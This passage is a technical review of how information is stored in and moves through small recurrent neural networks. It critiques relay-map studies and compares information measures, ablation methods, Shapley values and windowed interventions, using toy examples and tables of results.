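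| Scale of the plot | Memory task | Block task |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between maps | 0 to 1 | 0.86 to 0.98 |
| Overlap between units | 0.55 to 0.90 | 0.775 to 0.95 |
| Accuracy at delays of 0 to 9 steps | 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |

In the block task, even the lowest average correlation is therefore around 0.85 or higher. A simple network's maps at different steps closely resemble each other, so saying that information moves around in these networks is misleading. Any large movement must occur in the memory task.

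The paper does not give a chance level for the overlap scores, which makes them hard to interpret. Suppose a concept occupies nine of the 12 units at every step. Even if those nine were random each time, on average 75% of them would also have held the concept at the previous step. With three units, the figure would be 25%. Smearing therefore raises the overlap whether or not the information stays in the same units.

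The ranking algorithm can also make information appear to move between units when it has not. If two units hold nearly identical copies of a concept, a tiny difference between them can decide which one gets the high running total. The same unit would come out ahead at every step in a GRU whose values have settled, but the high score could jump back and forth in a simple network whose values fluctuate, even though both units held the concept throughout. A map of each unit's plain mutual information would show this, because both units would keep a high score.

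The steps that the scores compare also matter, but the paper does not specify them. A network trained with a delay of one step must answer one step after the last input, and its training does not reward keeping the information any longer. If the scores compared the same steps for every network, some of the movement in networks with short delays happened after the answer was due.

### Earlier work on moving memories

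Adami's group had followed memories over time before. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) introduced the measure R and examined how representations form while an agent carries out a task. *Understanding memories of the past in the context of different complex neural network architectures* (Bohm, Kirkpatrick and Hintze, 2022) extended R to distinguish memories of different moments in the past and to locate the units that hold each one. It applied the extended measure to networks trained by backpropagation and by a genetic algorithm. Hintze and colleagues cite this work for the possibility that a concept moves from one set of units to another at each step.

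Neuroscientists had a similar question about brains, because in some recordings the same neurons stay active throughout a delay, and in others neurons fire one after another. *Recurrent Network Models Of Sequence Generation And Memory* (2016) showed that a firing sequence can store a choice. Its models started with random connections, and training changed only a fraction of them. This small amount of structure was enough to reproduce the firing sequences recorded in the posterior parietal cortex, and the sequences could retain whether an early cue had indicated a left or a right turn. To retain the cue, the sequence must differ between cues, because one that runs identically in every trial carries information about elapsed time but not about the cue.

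Orhan and Ma (2019), in *A diverse range of factors affect the nature of neural representations underlying short-term memory*, investigated when trained networks use sequential activity for memory and when they use persistent activity. They trained recurrent networks on several memory tasks under many conditions and scored how sequential the activity was. The score is high if units peak at different times and each peak stands out from the unit's other activity. Activity fell along one spectrum, from nearly persistent to sequential. Fixed delays favoured more sequential activity and variable delays more persistent activity, the same effect that Hintze and colleagues later found with relay maps. This agreement strengthens the case that the effect is real, because Orhan and Ma's score does not depend on the greedy ranking. However, the score measures when units are active, not what information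 they carry.

In *Dynamical Phases of Short-Term Memory Mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya and colleagues (2025) describe two mechanisms that can produce such sequences. In one, the hidden state passes through a region where it changes very slowly. In the other, it follows a closed loop called a limit cycle. They trained and evaluated about 80,000 networks to test a theory of which mechanism training produces.

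### A ring of 12 units

A network can move every bit it holds to a different unit without losing any. Suppose 12 units form a ring, and at each step every unit copies the value that the unit before it held one step earlier. If units 1, 5 and 9 each hold one bit, units 2, 6 and 10 hold those bits one step later. After 12 steps, the bits are back where they started, and they can circulate indefinitely.

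This memory would look as unstable as possible by the scores in the 2025 study. Each concept moves to a different unit at the next step, so the overlap is 0. Each concept's map has a single 1 and eleven 0s, and the correlation between successive maps is −1/11, or about −0.09.

If tanh with a weight of 2 replaces the copying rule, the ring also corrects small errors. A stored value settles near 0.96 or −0.96 as it travels. If a disturbance reduces it from 0.96 to 0.5, the next three values are 0.76, 0.91 and 0.95.

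Conversely, information can fade while staying in one unit. In the earlier example of a unit with a self-weight of 0.5, a value of 1 or −1 shrinks to about 0.03 or −0.03 after five steps. A map made from noiseless recordings would still show one full bit in that unit. But if readings of the value had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the sign would be wrong about 29% of the time.

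*Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks* analyses a class of networks that includes the copying ring. Their weight matrices are orthogonal, so each update preserves the distance between any two hidden states. The paper shows that these networks can store long sequences and that their capacity grows with the number of units. It measures memory by training a separate readout for each delay k and calculating how well it reconstructs the input from k steps earlier. A line of 12 copying units that takes a new input at one end and drops its oldest value at the other would get a perfect score for the 12 latest inputs and 0 for anything older. The movement of inputs from unit to unit does not affect this score.

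Some tasks require information to move between units. In the n-back task of Bohm and colleagues, eight binary units must hold the eight latest random bits. If each bit stayed in one unit, the network would have to overwrite a different unit at every step, and its outputs would have to read from different units in turn. The network would then need to track which unit came next, but eight units filled with random bits can't store that as well. The simplest network that solves the task instead passes the bits along a chain of units.

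### Location, code and loss

A network can keep a stored bit while changing which units hold it (its location) or what the same unit's values mean (its code). The code changes, for example, in a unit with a self-weight of −2. The unit alternates between about 0.96 and −0.96, so a positive value means 1 at even steps and 0 at odd steps.

The table compares four ways of handling one bit. For each, an analyst fits a readout at one step, tries it unchanged at the next step, and then fits a new readout there.

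| Network | Correlation between maps | Old readout, one step later | New readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit with a self-weight of 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| One unit with a self-weight of −2 | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Ring of 12 copying units | −0.09 | 50% | 100% |
| One unit with a self-weight of 0 | undefined | 50% | 50% |

Only the last network loses the bit. The alternating unit has a perfectly stable map, yet the old readout is wrong every time. Therefore, neither poor accuracy at an untrained delay nor a change in the relay map is evidence that a network has lost the bit.

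This may help explain why, in the 2025 plots, the networks with steadier maps seem to fail more badly at untrained delays. The block task has the steadier maps, but its accuracy scale extends down to 0.5, the level of guessing for a binary concept, while the memory task's scale stops at 0.75. The difference in failure is real only if the averages come close to those lower limits. A changing code would produce steadier maps with worse failures, but so could a loss of information after the trained delay. Retraining only the output layer at each new delay, with the recurrent weights fixed, would distinguish the two, because accuracy would recover only if the information was still there.

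The same reasoning suggests why training on mixed delays reduces movement. The output weights do not change between steps, so an output that must work after both one step and five steps needs a signal that the same weights can read at both times. Storing the signal in fixed units is a simple solution, but there are others. For example, each of three bits could circulate in its own ring of four copying units, with the other three units in the ring at 0. An output that adds the four values in a ring gets the same total wherever the bit is. This network would answer correctly at every delay, although its relay map would change completely at each step.

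Knockouts are also harder to interpret when information moves between units. In the 12-unit ring, setting unit 5 to 0 for one step destroys at most the one bit it holds. Holding it at 0 for 12 steps destroys all three bits, which makes the unit look essential to every concept. *Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization* avoids this by intervening in short windows. In a network trained to store and switch between states depending on context, the study found separate circuits for maintaining a memory and for changing it.

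### Does movement show difficulty?

Hintze and colleagues say the shifting representations suggest that simple networks "face challenges in preserving information over extended sequences". They add that this probably contributes to these networks' weaker performance at long time lags.

They analysed only networks that had reached 98% accuracy, which counts against this reading. To recall a fair bit that accurately, a network must hold at least 0.86 bits of information about it at every step of the delay. Any movement up to the trained delay therefore happened in networks that were preserving the information.

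The paper also describes the information in simple networks as tending to "diffuse randomly", but the same input sequence sends information along the same route every time, because the trained weights are fixed and the networks have no noise. The information must also be in a form that the output layer can read at the trained delay. The movement may look irregular on a map, but it results from training as much as the stable storage in an LSTM does.

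Simple recurrent networks are known to have trouble with long delays. Hintze and colleagues mention the standard explanation, that the gradients used in training vanish or explode as they pass back through many steps. This makes it hard for a network to learn to store information, but a network that has learned to do so may store it perfectly well. Kurtkaya and colleagues likewise derive a critical learning rate, dependent on the length of the delay, above which a network cannot learn the task. The unreported share of training runs that failed at each delay would be better evidence of difficulty than the maps.

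Moving information between units could still make a network less robust. The network may be harder to use when the time of the answer is unpredictable, and each additional connection on the route is another place where damage could interrupt the transfer. These hypotheses could be tested by damaging moving and stationary memories in networks with equal accuracy.

### Coordinates other than single units

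A change on a unit-by-unit map can also reflect the choice of units as coordinates. Suppose two units hold two independent bits, S₁ and S₂, each coded as 1 or −1, and the weights rotate the hidden state by 45 degrees per step:

| Step | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | S₁ | S₂ |
| 1 | (S₁ − S₂)/√2 | (S₁ + S₂)/√2 |
| 2 | −S₂ | S₁ |

At step 0, each unit has 1 bit of information about one of the two facts, S₁ or S₂. At step 1, each unit has half a bit about each fact, and at step 2, the facts have swapped units. An analyst would see smearing appear and vanish within two steps. The two units together hold 2 bits throughout, and in coordinates that rotate with the state, S₁ stays on one axis and S₂ on the other.

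*Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) proposes an algorithm that builds coordinates around the stored variables. These coordinates reveal variables that share the same units and the role those variables play in storage and computation. A list of single units can obscure both. The approach is most useful for finding out how a network works, but an engineer who wants to remove or disable particular units still needs to know what each one does.

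### The raw cue or a binary version

A relay map is also limited by which facts the analyst asks about. In the memory task, a unit that stores the exact sensor reading and a unit that stores only whether the reading was above or below the mean can both score the full bit.

*A ghost mechanism* (2025) describes a network trained to report a cue of +1 or −1 after a short delay. During training, the network abruptly acquired two attractors (states that nearby states move towards), one for each answer. One would expect the network to retain only the cue's sign, because if an intermediate cue such as 0.6 led to the same attractor as a cue of 1, the difference between the resulting states would shrink with every step.

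*The Cue or not the Cue?* (2025) tested whether trained networks discard such differences. It trained networks on the same type of task using only binary cues, then presented cues with continuous values. It fitted linear probes to estimate the original value from a weighted sum of the hidden units during the delay. The probes reconstructed the values with high fidelity across many conditions and several memory mechanisms, so the networks had kept details that their task never required.

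The result shows that a network's hidden state can contain much more information than a map of task concepts suggests. It is less clear how much of that information the network could use. In a network without noise, a probe can magnify differences too small to affect the output, just as very fine bins can reveal information that no later unit uses. Repeating the test with noise in the hidden units would show how robust the stored information is.

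### Memory as distance between states

Qin and Sharpee (2026), in *Information dynamics and Memory in Neural Networks through Fisher Information Diffusion*, treat memory as something a network can carry in changing activity. By their account, a network remembers two inputs if the hidden states they lead to remain distinguishable, even if both states keep changing. They measure this with Fisher information, which describes how precisely an observer could detect a small change in the input from the noisy hidden state. If every unit has independent noise with variance σ², and h_i is the noise-free value of unit i, the Fisher information about an input s is

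J = (1/σ²) Σ (dh_i/ds)²

The sum runs over all units, so J does not depend on which of them responds to the input. In the copying ring, a small change in one stored value moves to the next unit at full size, and J stays at 1/σ². In a linear unit with a self-weight of 0.5, each step halves the change and reduces J to a quarter of its previous value. If new noise instead enters at every step and accumulates, J after k steps is 1/(kσ²) both for the ring and for a linear unit that holds its value with a self-weight of 1, so moving the information between units loses no more of it than keeping it in one unit.

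Qin and Sharpee derive how Fisher information spreads between groups of units. They find that reliable memory in structured networks requires the network to be near criticality, where the spectral radius of its weight matrix (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is close to 1. The inputs and outputs must also line up with the directions in which the network preserves information, so the common rule that memory is best near criticality is not sufficient on its own. For example, a network of two linear units with self-weights of 1 and 0 has a spectral radius of 1, but if the input reaches only the second unit, it is lost after one step.

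They used the theory to set the initial weights of recurrent networks. On a sequence-copying task and on handwritten digits presented as sequences, these networks learned faster and became more accurate than networks with standard random initial weights. This supports the theory only indirectly, since better initial weights could also help by keeping gradients from vanishing or exploding.

Fisher information can miss a memory that a relay map would find. The tanh unit with a self-weight of 2, for example, shrinks small differences between starting values. With constant noise, its Fisher information about the starting value falls about 36-fold per step when the unit's value is near 0.96, although the sign remains easy to read. A network that has reduced a cue to a yes or no could therefore perform its task perfectly with almost no Fisher information about the cue's exact value. The theory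 also tracks information across groups of units, so it can show that a group holds a memory without identifying which of its units an experimenter should examine.

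## Interventions as a test of information measures, 2019 to 2026

An information map cannot show whether the network depends on the mapped units, so experimenters have to change those units to find out. In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020) defined what it means for information about one fact to travel through a network. They later tested whether their measure predicts the effect of cutting a connection.

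### Following one message through a network

Venkatesh and colleagues track information about a specific random variable, the message M, which transfer entropy does not do. In a memory task, M could be the bit to recall. They unroll the network in time into a graph with a copy of every unit for each time step. Edges run from the copies at one step to the copies at the next, and an edge from a unit to its own next copy represents memory.

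They then looked for a rule to decide which edges carry M. They required that a message that has vanished from every edge at one step cannot reappear later. This requirement is violated if an edge counts as carrying M whenever the value it transmits shares information with M. For example, if one unit sends M XOR Z and another sends the random bit Z, neither value alone shares information with M. The message would therefore disappear for one step, then return when a third unit combines the two.

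Conditioning on one other edge solves this case, but not one in which two random bits mask M. Conditioning on all the other edges fails if M XOR Z and Z both travel in duplicate, because each value then adds nothing to the rest. The final rule therefore tries every combination. An edge with value X carries M if

I(M;X|X′) > 0

for at least one set X′ of values on other edges at the same step. The set can be empty, which covers edges that are informative alone. To turn the rule into a score, called M-information flow, Venkatesh and colleagues take the largest value that this quantity reaches over all sets. Each unit of the XOR pair then scores 1 bit, and so does each unit of the copy pair.

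Relay information conditions on all the remaining units, so it is 0 for each of the four units in a duplicated XOR pair. This correctly predicts that a network with a suitable readout can do without any one of them. M-information flow is 1 bit for each of these units, which correctly marks them as places where the message is present, but it cannot distinguish units the network needs from units it can do without.

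### What the path theorem guarantees

The main theorem guarantees that if a unit's outgoing values depend on M, at least one unbroken path of message-carrying edges leads from the input to that unit. The theorem assumes that every edge, including the memory edges, is recorded without noise and that the message enters only at the first step. If a unit is not recorded, the path may appear to have a gap.

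The theorem does not guarantee that the network uses a given path. Suppose a unit receives M from two sources but responds to only one. Both edges carry M, and Venkatesh and colleagues acknowledge that it may take an intervention to reveal which source matters. The rule also counts the edge that transmits Z as carrying M, although Z was never computed from M. Z and M XOR Z have the same statistical relationship to M, so no measure based on the recorded values at that step can treat them differently. Removing either one destroys the message if the next unit combines them, but both still count as carrying M even if that unit ignores them.

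In a standard recurrent network, the theorem barely narrows down the path. Each unit sends the same value through all its outgoing weights, so either all its non-zero connections carry M or none do. If three of 12 fully connected units carry M at each of five steps, 3⁵ = 243 paths qualify.

Venkatesh and colleagues estimate that checking all sets of edges becomes prohibitive above about five or six fully connected units. If each unit sends only one value, shared by all its outgoing edges, an analyst can check sets of units instead, and a 12-unit network requires only 2,048 sets for each unit. At a 5% significance level, however, a unit unrelated to M would still produce about 102 false positives in 2,048 tests, and one is enough to mark it as carrying M. Stricter thresholds reduce the false positives but miss weak flows.

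### Pruning connections by their information flow

In *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (2021), Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues trained small classifiers on biased data and then pruned them by weakening or removing connections. In one task, a network used education, working hours and age to predict whether a person in the 1994 US census had a high income. The researchers selected the records so that two thirds of the men and one third of the women had high incomes. The network never received a person's sex as an input, but its predictions could still reveal it.

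For each hidden unit, they estimated a flow about the true label, which supports accuracy, and a flow about the protected attribute, here sex, which produces bias. To do this, they trained separate classifiers to guess the label and the attribute from the units' values. If a variable has two equally likely values, a classifier that guesses it correctly 89% of the time shows that the units hold at least 0.5 bits of information about it. They scored each edge by multiplying the flow of the unit it leaves by the absolute value of the edge's weight.

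They then removed each edge individually and measured the change in accuracy and bias, using 100 networks for each design. The table gives the correlation between an edge's flow and the resulting change. A negative correlation means that removing edges with more flow caused a larger drop.

| Network | Accuracy, first layer | Accuracy, last layer | Bias, first layer | Bias, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
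| Synthetic data, 3 hidden units | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.47 | −0.03 |
| Census data, 3 hidden units | −0.77 | −0.11 | −0.52 | −0.18 |
| Census data, 6 hidden units | −0.57 | −0.04 | −0.62 | −0.10 |
| Handwritten digits, 30 hidden units | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.04 | +0.12 |

Flow was a useful predictor in the early layers of the small networks, where the best correlation accounted for about 59% of the variance. It was almost useless in the last layer. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute this to the two output units encoding the same answer, so that cutting an edge to one leaves the other intact. Flow also predicted little in the digit network, probably because no single edge mattered much.

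The next experiment gradually weakened the units or edges with the most bias flow relative to accuracy flow. On the synthetic data, this reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 2. Weakening those with the most accuracy flow relative to bias flow increased bias. In a control on the census data, choosing at random gave results between those of the two selection methods.

The results for whole units are better evidence that information matters than the results for single edges. An edge's score includes its weight, and removing a large weight is likely to have a large effect regardless of what the edge transmits. The score can also change without any change in the network's behaviour. For example, dividing a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the outputs of these networks unchanged but raises the scores of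 the outgoing edges tenfold. The ratio used to choose whole units does not include the weights, and pruning by it worked at least as well as pruning single edges.

### A gate that carries no message

Venkatesh and colleagues did not expect a perfect match, and they describe a case in which a unit with no flow affects the message. Suppose one unit holds M, a fair bit, and a second unit W is 0 or −2 at random. The output is M + W if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. W acts as a gate, because the output equals M when W is 0 and is always 0 when W is −2. W has no information about M on its own and adds none to the first unit's, so its flow is 0. Its relay information about M is also 0.

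Setting W to 0 nevertheless changes the output, unexpectedly increasing the information it carries about M from 0.311 bits to the full bit. A knockout study that measures only lost accuracy would miss this effect, as would a map of M. Such cases are likely in GRUs and LSTMs because their gates depend on the hidden state, and a unit that helps to open a gate may hold no information about the stored fact.

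### What a recurrent version would need

None of the pruned networks was recurrent, so the result may not hold for recurrent networks. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every time step, so pruning one weight removes the corresponding edge at every step of the unrolled graph. A connection might carry the message at one step and do something unrelated at the next. For the intervention and the measure to cover the same steps, an experimenter would have to block the connection at a single step or compare permanent pruning with a score that combines all the steps.

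The result is harder to interpret if information about M arrives at several steps, because each arrival is a new starting point for paths. A memory task in which each bit arrives once would be a good start, with the cell values also recorded if the network is an LSTM.

*Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration* applies a related intervention to recurrent networks that track their position in space. It groups units by the locations they respond to and prunes the connections between groups to trace how information moves. The pruning tests routes between groups, but not whether an information score could have predicted those routes.

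### What to put in place of a unit's value

The relay studies disabled units by setting them to 0. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, points out that 0 is an arbitrary value and not inherently neutral for the network. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) notes that a 0 can be unusual enough to send a strong signal of its own. The paper considers the mean a better substitute because it is the best general estimate when the receiver lacks the actual value.

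A toy network illustrates the difference. Unit A is 0 or 1 and holds the bit to report, unit C is always 1, and unit D is 1 or −1 at random. The network answers 1 if A + C + |D| is greater than 2.5 and 0 otherwise, so it is always right. The table shows its accuracy when an experimenter replaces one unit's value.

| Replaced unit | Zero | Random number from −1 to 1 | Mean | Value from another input, chosen at random | Best constant |
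|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, holds the bit | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C, always 1 | 50% | 63% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| D, 1 or −1 at random | 50% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Only A carries information about the answer, but zeroing makes A, C and D look equally important. Replacing a unit's value with its mean gives the right result for C but not for D, whose mean is 0, a value it never takes. Replacing it with the unit's value from another input gives the right result for all three, because C and D keep values with which the rest of the network works correctly.

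Swapping also has a weakness, because it can combine values that are normal individually but never occur together in the intact network. In the copy pair, if one active unit is enough to make the output 1, setting the other to 0 does not reduce accuracy. Replacing that other unit's value with its value from another input reduces accuracy to 75%, because the two units then disagree half the time, and the output is wrong whenever the swapped unit is 1 and the correct answer is 0.

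The last column of the table corresponds to the method in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), which replaces a unit with whichever constant does the least damage. In the copy pair, this would keep accuracy at 100% for either type of readout. The constant would be 0 if one active unit is enough and 1 if the output needs both. The method therefore separates the loss of a unit's information from the disruption caused by a bad substitute. However, the network may perform much better with the best constant than it would if the unit simply failed. The experimenter also has to find a new constant for each unit or set of units, and in a recurrent network perhaps for each time step.

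These differences affect results. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) looked for the smallest part of a language model that could still perform a task. Maintaining good performance required keeping more components with zeroing than with mean replacement. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) cites earlier findings that scores for such sub-networks depend on the replacement method, which makes studies hard to compare. The relay knockouts all used zeros, so repeating them with swapped values would show how much of the damage came from the zeros.

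### States the network never visits

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that several common interventions move a network into states unlike those it usually reaches. Sometimes the change is harmless, for example if it lies in a direction that doesn't affect the next layer. In other cases, it activates pathways that are normally dormant, and the experimenter may credit the altered unit with an effect it never has in practice. The paper reduces the problem by training the intervention to stay close to natural states, but it reports tests only in simple settings and offers no general way to tell harmful changes from harmless ones.

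In a recurrent network, an unfamiliar state can also persist, because each hidden state determines the next. Experimenters can partially check for this by measuring how far the altered state lies from the nearest recorded one, or by choosing a swap with a predictable result. For example, if a relay map identifies four units as carrying the brightness of a block, an experimenter could replace their values with those from a run in which only the brightness differed. If the map is right, the network should output the other brightness and still give the correct size and direction. General damage can easily reduce accuracy to chance, but it would rarely produce this specific change.

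*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) used a similar approach on recurrent networks that steer an agent to a goal. Agents that started normally most often needed about 250 steps to settle on a solution. When the researchers inserted a hidden state from an agent that had already settled, this fell to about 50. They then kept only certain directions of that state, chosen by a correlation analysis, and randomised the rest. The figure stayed at about 50, which shows that the chosen directions were sufficient to convey the solution, whereas a knockout tests whether a unit is necessary. Because these directions combine many units, the test does not identify individual units.

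### Testing units in every combination

The effect of removing a unit depends on which other units are present. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, accounts for this. Starting with no units, one adds them one at a time and records how much each addition changes the result. A unit's Shapley value is the average change from adding it, taken over all possible orders.

The table compares this measure with the others for the two toy pairs. The output is A OR B for the copy pair and A XOR B for the XOR pair. The experimenter disables a unit by setting it to 0. Accuracy is 50% with both units disabled and 100% with both active.

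| Measure, for each unit | Copy pair | XOR pair |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| M-information flow | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Relay information | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Accuracy lost by removing only this unit | 0 points | 50 points |
| Accuracy gained by adding only this unit | 50 points | 0 points |
| Shapley value | 25 points | 25 points |

Mutual information matches the gain from adding a unit alone, and relay information matches the loss from removing it alone. The Shapley value shows that both pairs matter, which neither single test does. But it is the same for both, so it does not show whether the network has a spare copy. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) treats the Shapley value as the mean of a distribution of effects, one for each combination of the other parts. Reporting the whole distribution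 would distinguish the two pairs. With 12 units, this requires testing 2,048 combinations per unit, which is practical in a small network.

### Activity and causal contribution

In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) used Shapley values to test whether a unit's activity reveals its contribution to the output. They trained an echo state network with 36 units to continue a chaotic time series. During the test, the network generated the continuation without input from the original series. They removed units by setting all their incoming and outgoing weights to 0. Because 36 units have about 69 billion possible subsets, they used a random sample of removal orders.

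When applied to the network's output instead of an accuracy score, the method gave each unit a contribution at every time step, and these contributions added up to the output. In a simple sum of 30 waves, each wave's contribution was identical to the wave. Passing the sum through a tanh function distorted the contributions, because the effect of removing one wave then depended on all the others.

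In the trained network, the units' contributions to the output differed greatly from their activity. The correlation between the two was positive for some units and negative for others, and units with very similar activity could make very different contributions. One unit's activity varied only between −0.0003 and 0.007, but it contributed considerably to the output. The readout weights explained part of the difference. The unit with the largest weight had a small range of activity and a large range of contributions, while the unit with the smallest weight showed the reverse. This pattern held in 50 repetitions with different random seeds.

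An information map could easily miss the nearly silent unit. With three bins of equal width between −1 and 1, the unit's entropy is 0. A median split would give the unit up to 1 bit of information, but it would also give up to 1 bit to a nearly silent unit that has no effect on the output.

The experiment compared contributions with activity, not with information, so it is only indirect evidence about information measures. Fakhar and colleagues also retrained the readout after each removal to keep the network stable, so the measured contributions combine the effects of removal and retraining. Retraining could let other units compensate for the removed unit, making it appear less necessary than it is to the original readout. They provide a version without retraining in a supplement. Because the task is chaotic, small differences between the two series can also grow over time, so a removal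 that matters little at first may cause a large difference later.

A unit's contribution also measures only its effect on the output, not what information the unit encodes. If a network stores the exact value of a cue but outputs only its sign, units that store the extra detail may contribute nothing, although an information map of the cue's value would show them. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) extends the Shapley method to multidimensional outputs, which could at least show which outputs each unit affects.

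### Interventions in short windows of time

Hintze and colleagues disabled units at one time step, just after the last informative input. This tests units that store information at that moment, but not units that helped store it earlier or will help retrieve it later. *Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization* repeats the intervention in different time windows to look for circuits, groups of units that perform a task together. In one test, a network had to infer the hidden state of a random process from a series of observations. The circuits it found were as good as the full network for decoding that state, even when the researchers added noise.

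The method also estimates how strongly each connection acts at each step. For a simple tanh network, the effect of a small change in unit j on the next value of unit i is

∂h_i(t+1)/∂h_j(t) = (1 − h_i(t+1)²) W_ij

A weight of 2 has an effective strength of about 2 when the receiving unit's next value is near 0, but only about 0.17 when that value is near 0.96. A fixed list of weights can therefore give a misleading picture of a working network.

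Effective strength can also mislead when used without interventions. The unit that stores a bit near 0.96 or −0.96 with a self-weight of 2 has an effective self-connection of only 0.17, yet cutting this connection would send the unit to 0 and erase the bit. Effective strength describes the effect of small changes, and a knockout is a large change, so combining the two methods is sensible.

The most informative test used the network that switches between stored states depending on context. Each unit could only excite or only inhibit others, as most neurons do. Excitatory units dominated the memory circuit, and inhibitory units became involved when the network switched states. When the context changed, the memory circuit stayed the same while a separate gating circuit reorganised.

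A map of the stored state could miss that gating circuit because its units, like the gate W, may carry no information about the state they control. A map could find them if the analyst also listed the context as a concept, but the analyst would have to know in advance that the context matters. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes another type of unit that is easier to find by intervention. Its networks jump at random between two regions of their hidden state, and a small group of "kick neurons" triggers the jumps. Silencing these units stopped the jumps, and amplifying them made the network overshoot. The same changes to a control group of units left the jumps intact, which is strong evidence that the kick neurons have this specific role.

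*MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* uses a closely related method and reports that it is more robust than choosing units by correlation. This does not show whether interventions outperform information measures, because correlation is a much weaker measure that misses both units of an XOR pair.

Windowed knockouts of single units can miss redundant copies of a bit, which mutual information reveals immediately. An experimenter could find the copies by disabling several units together, but testing every non-empty subset of 12 units at each of 15 steps would take 61,425 experiments. An information map can shorten the list of experiments. Venkatesh and colleagues propose this use for their measure in neuroscience, where researchers can intervene at only a few sites and may not be able to reverse the intervention.
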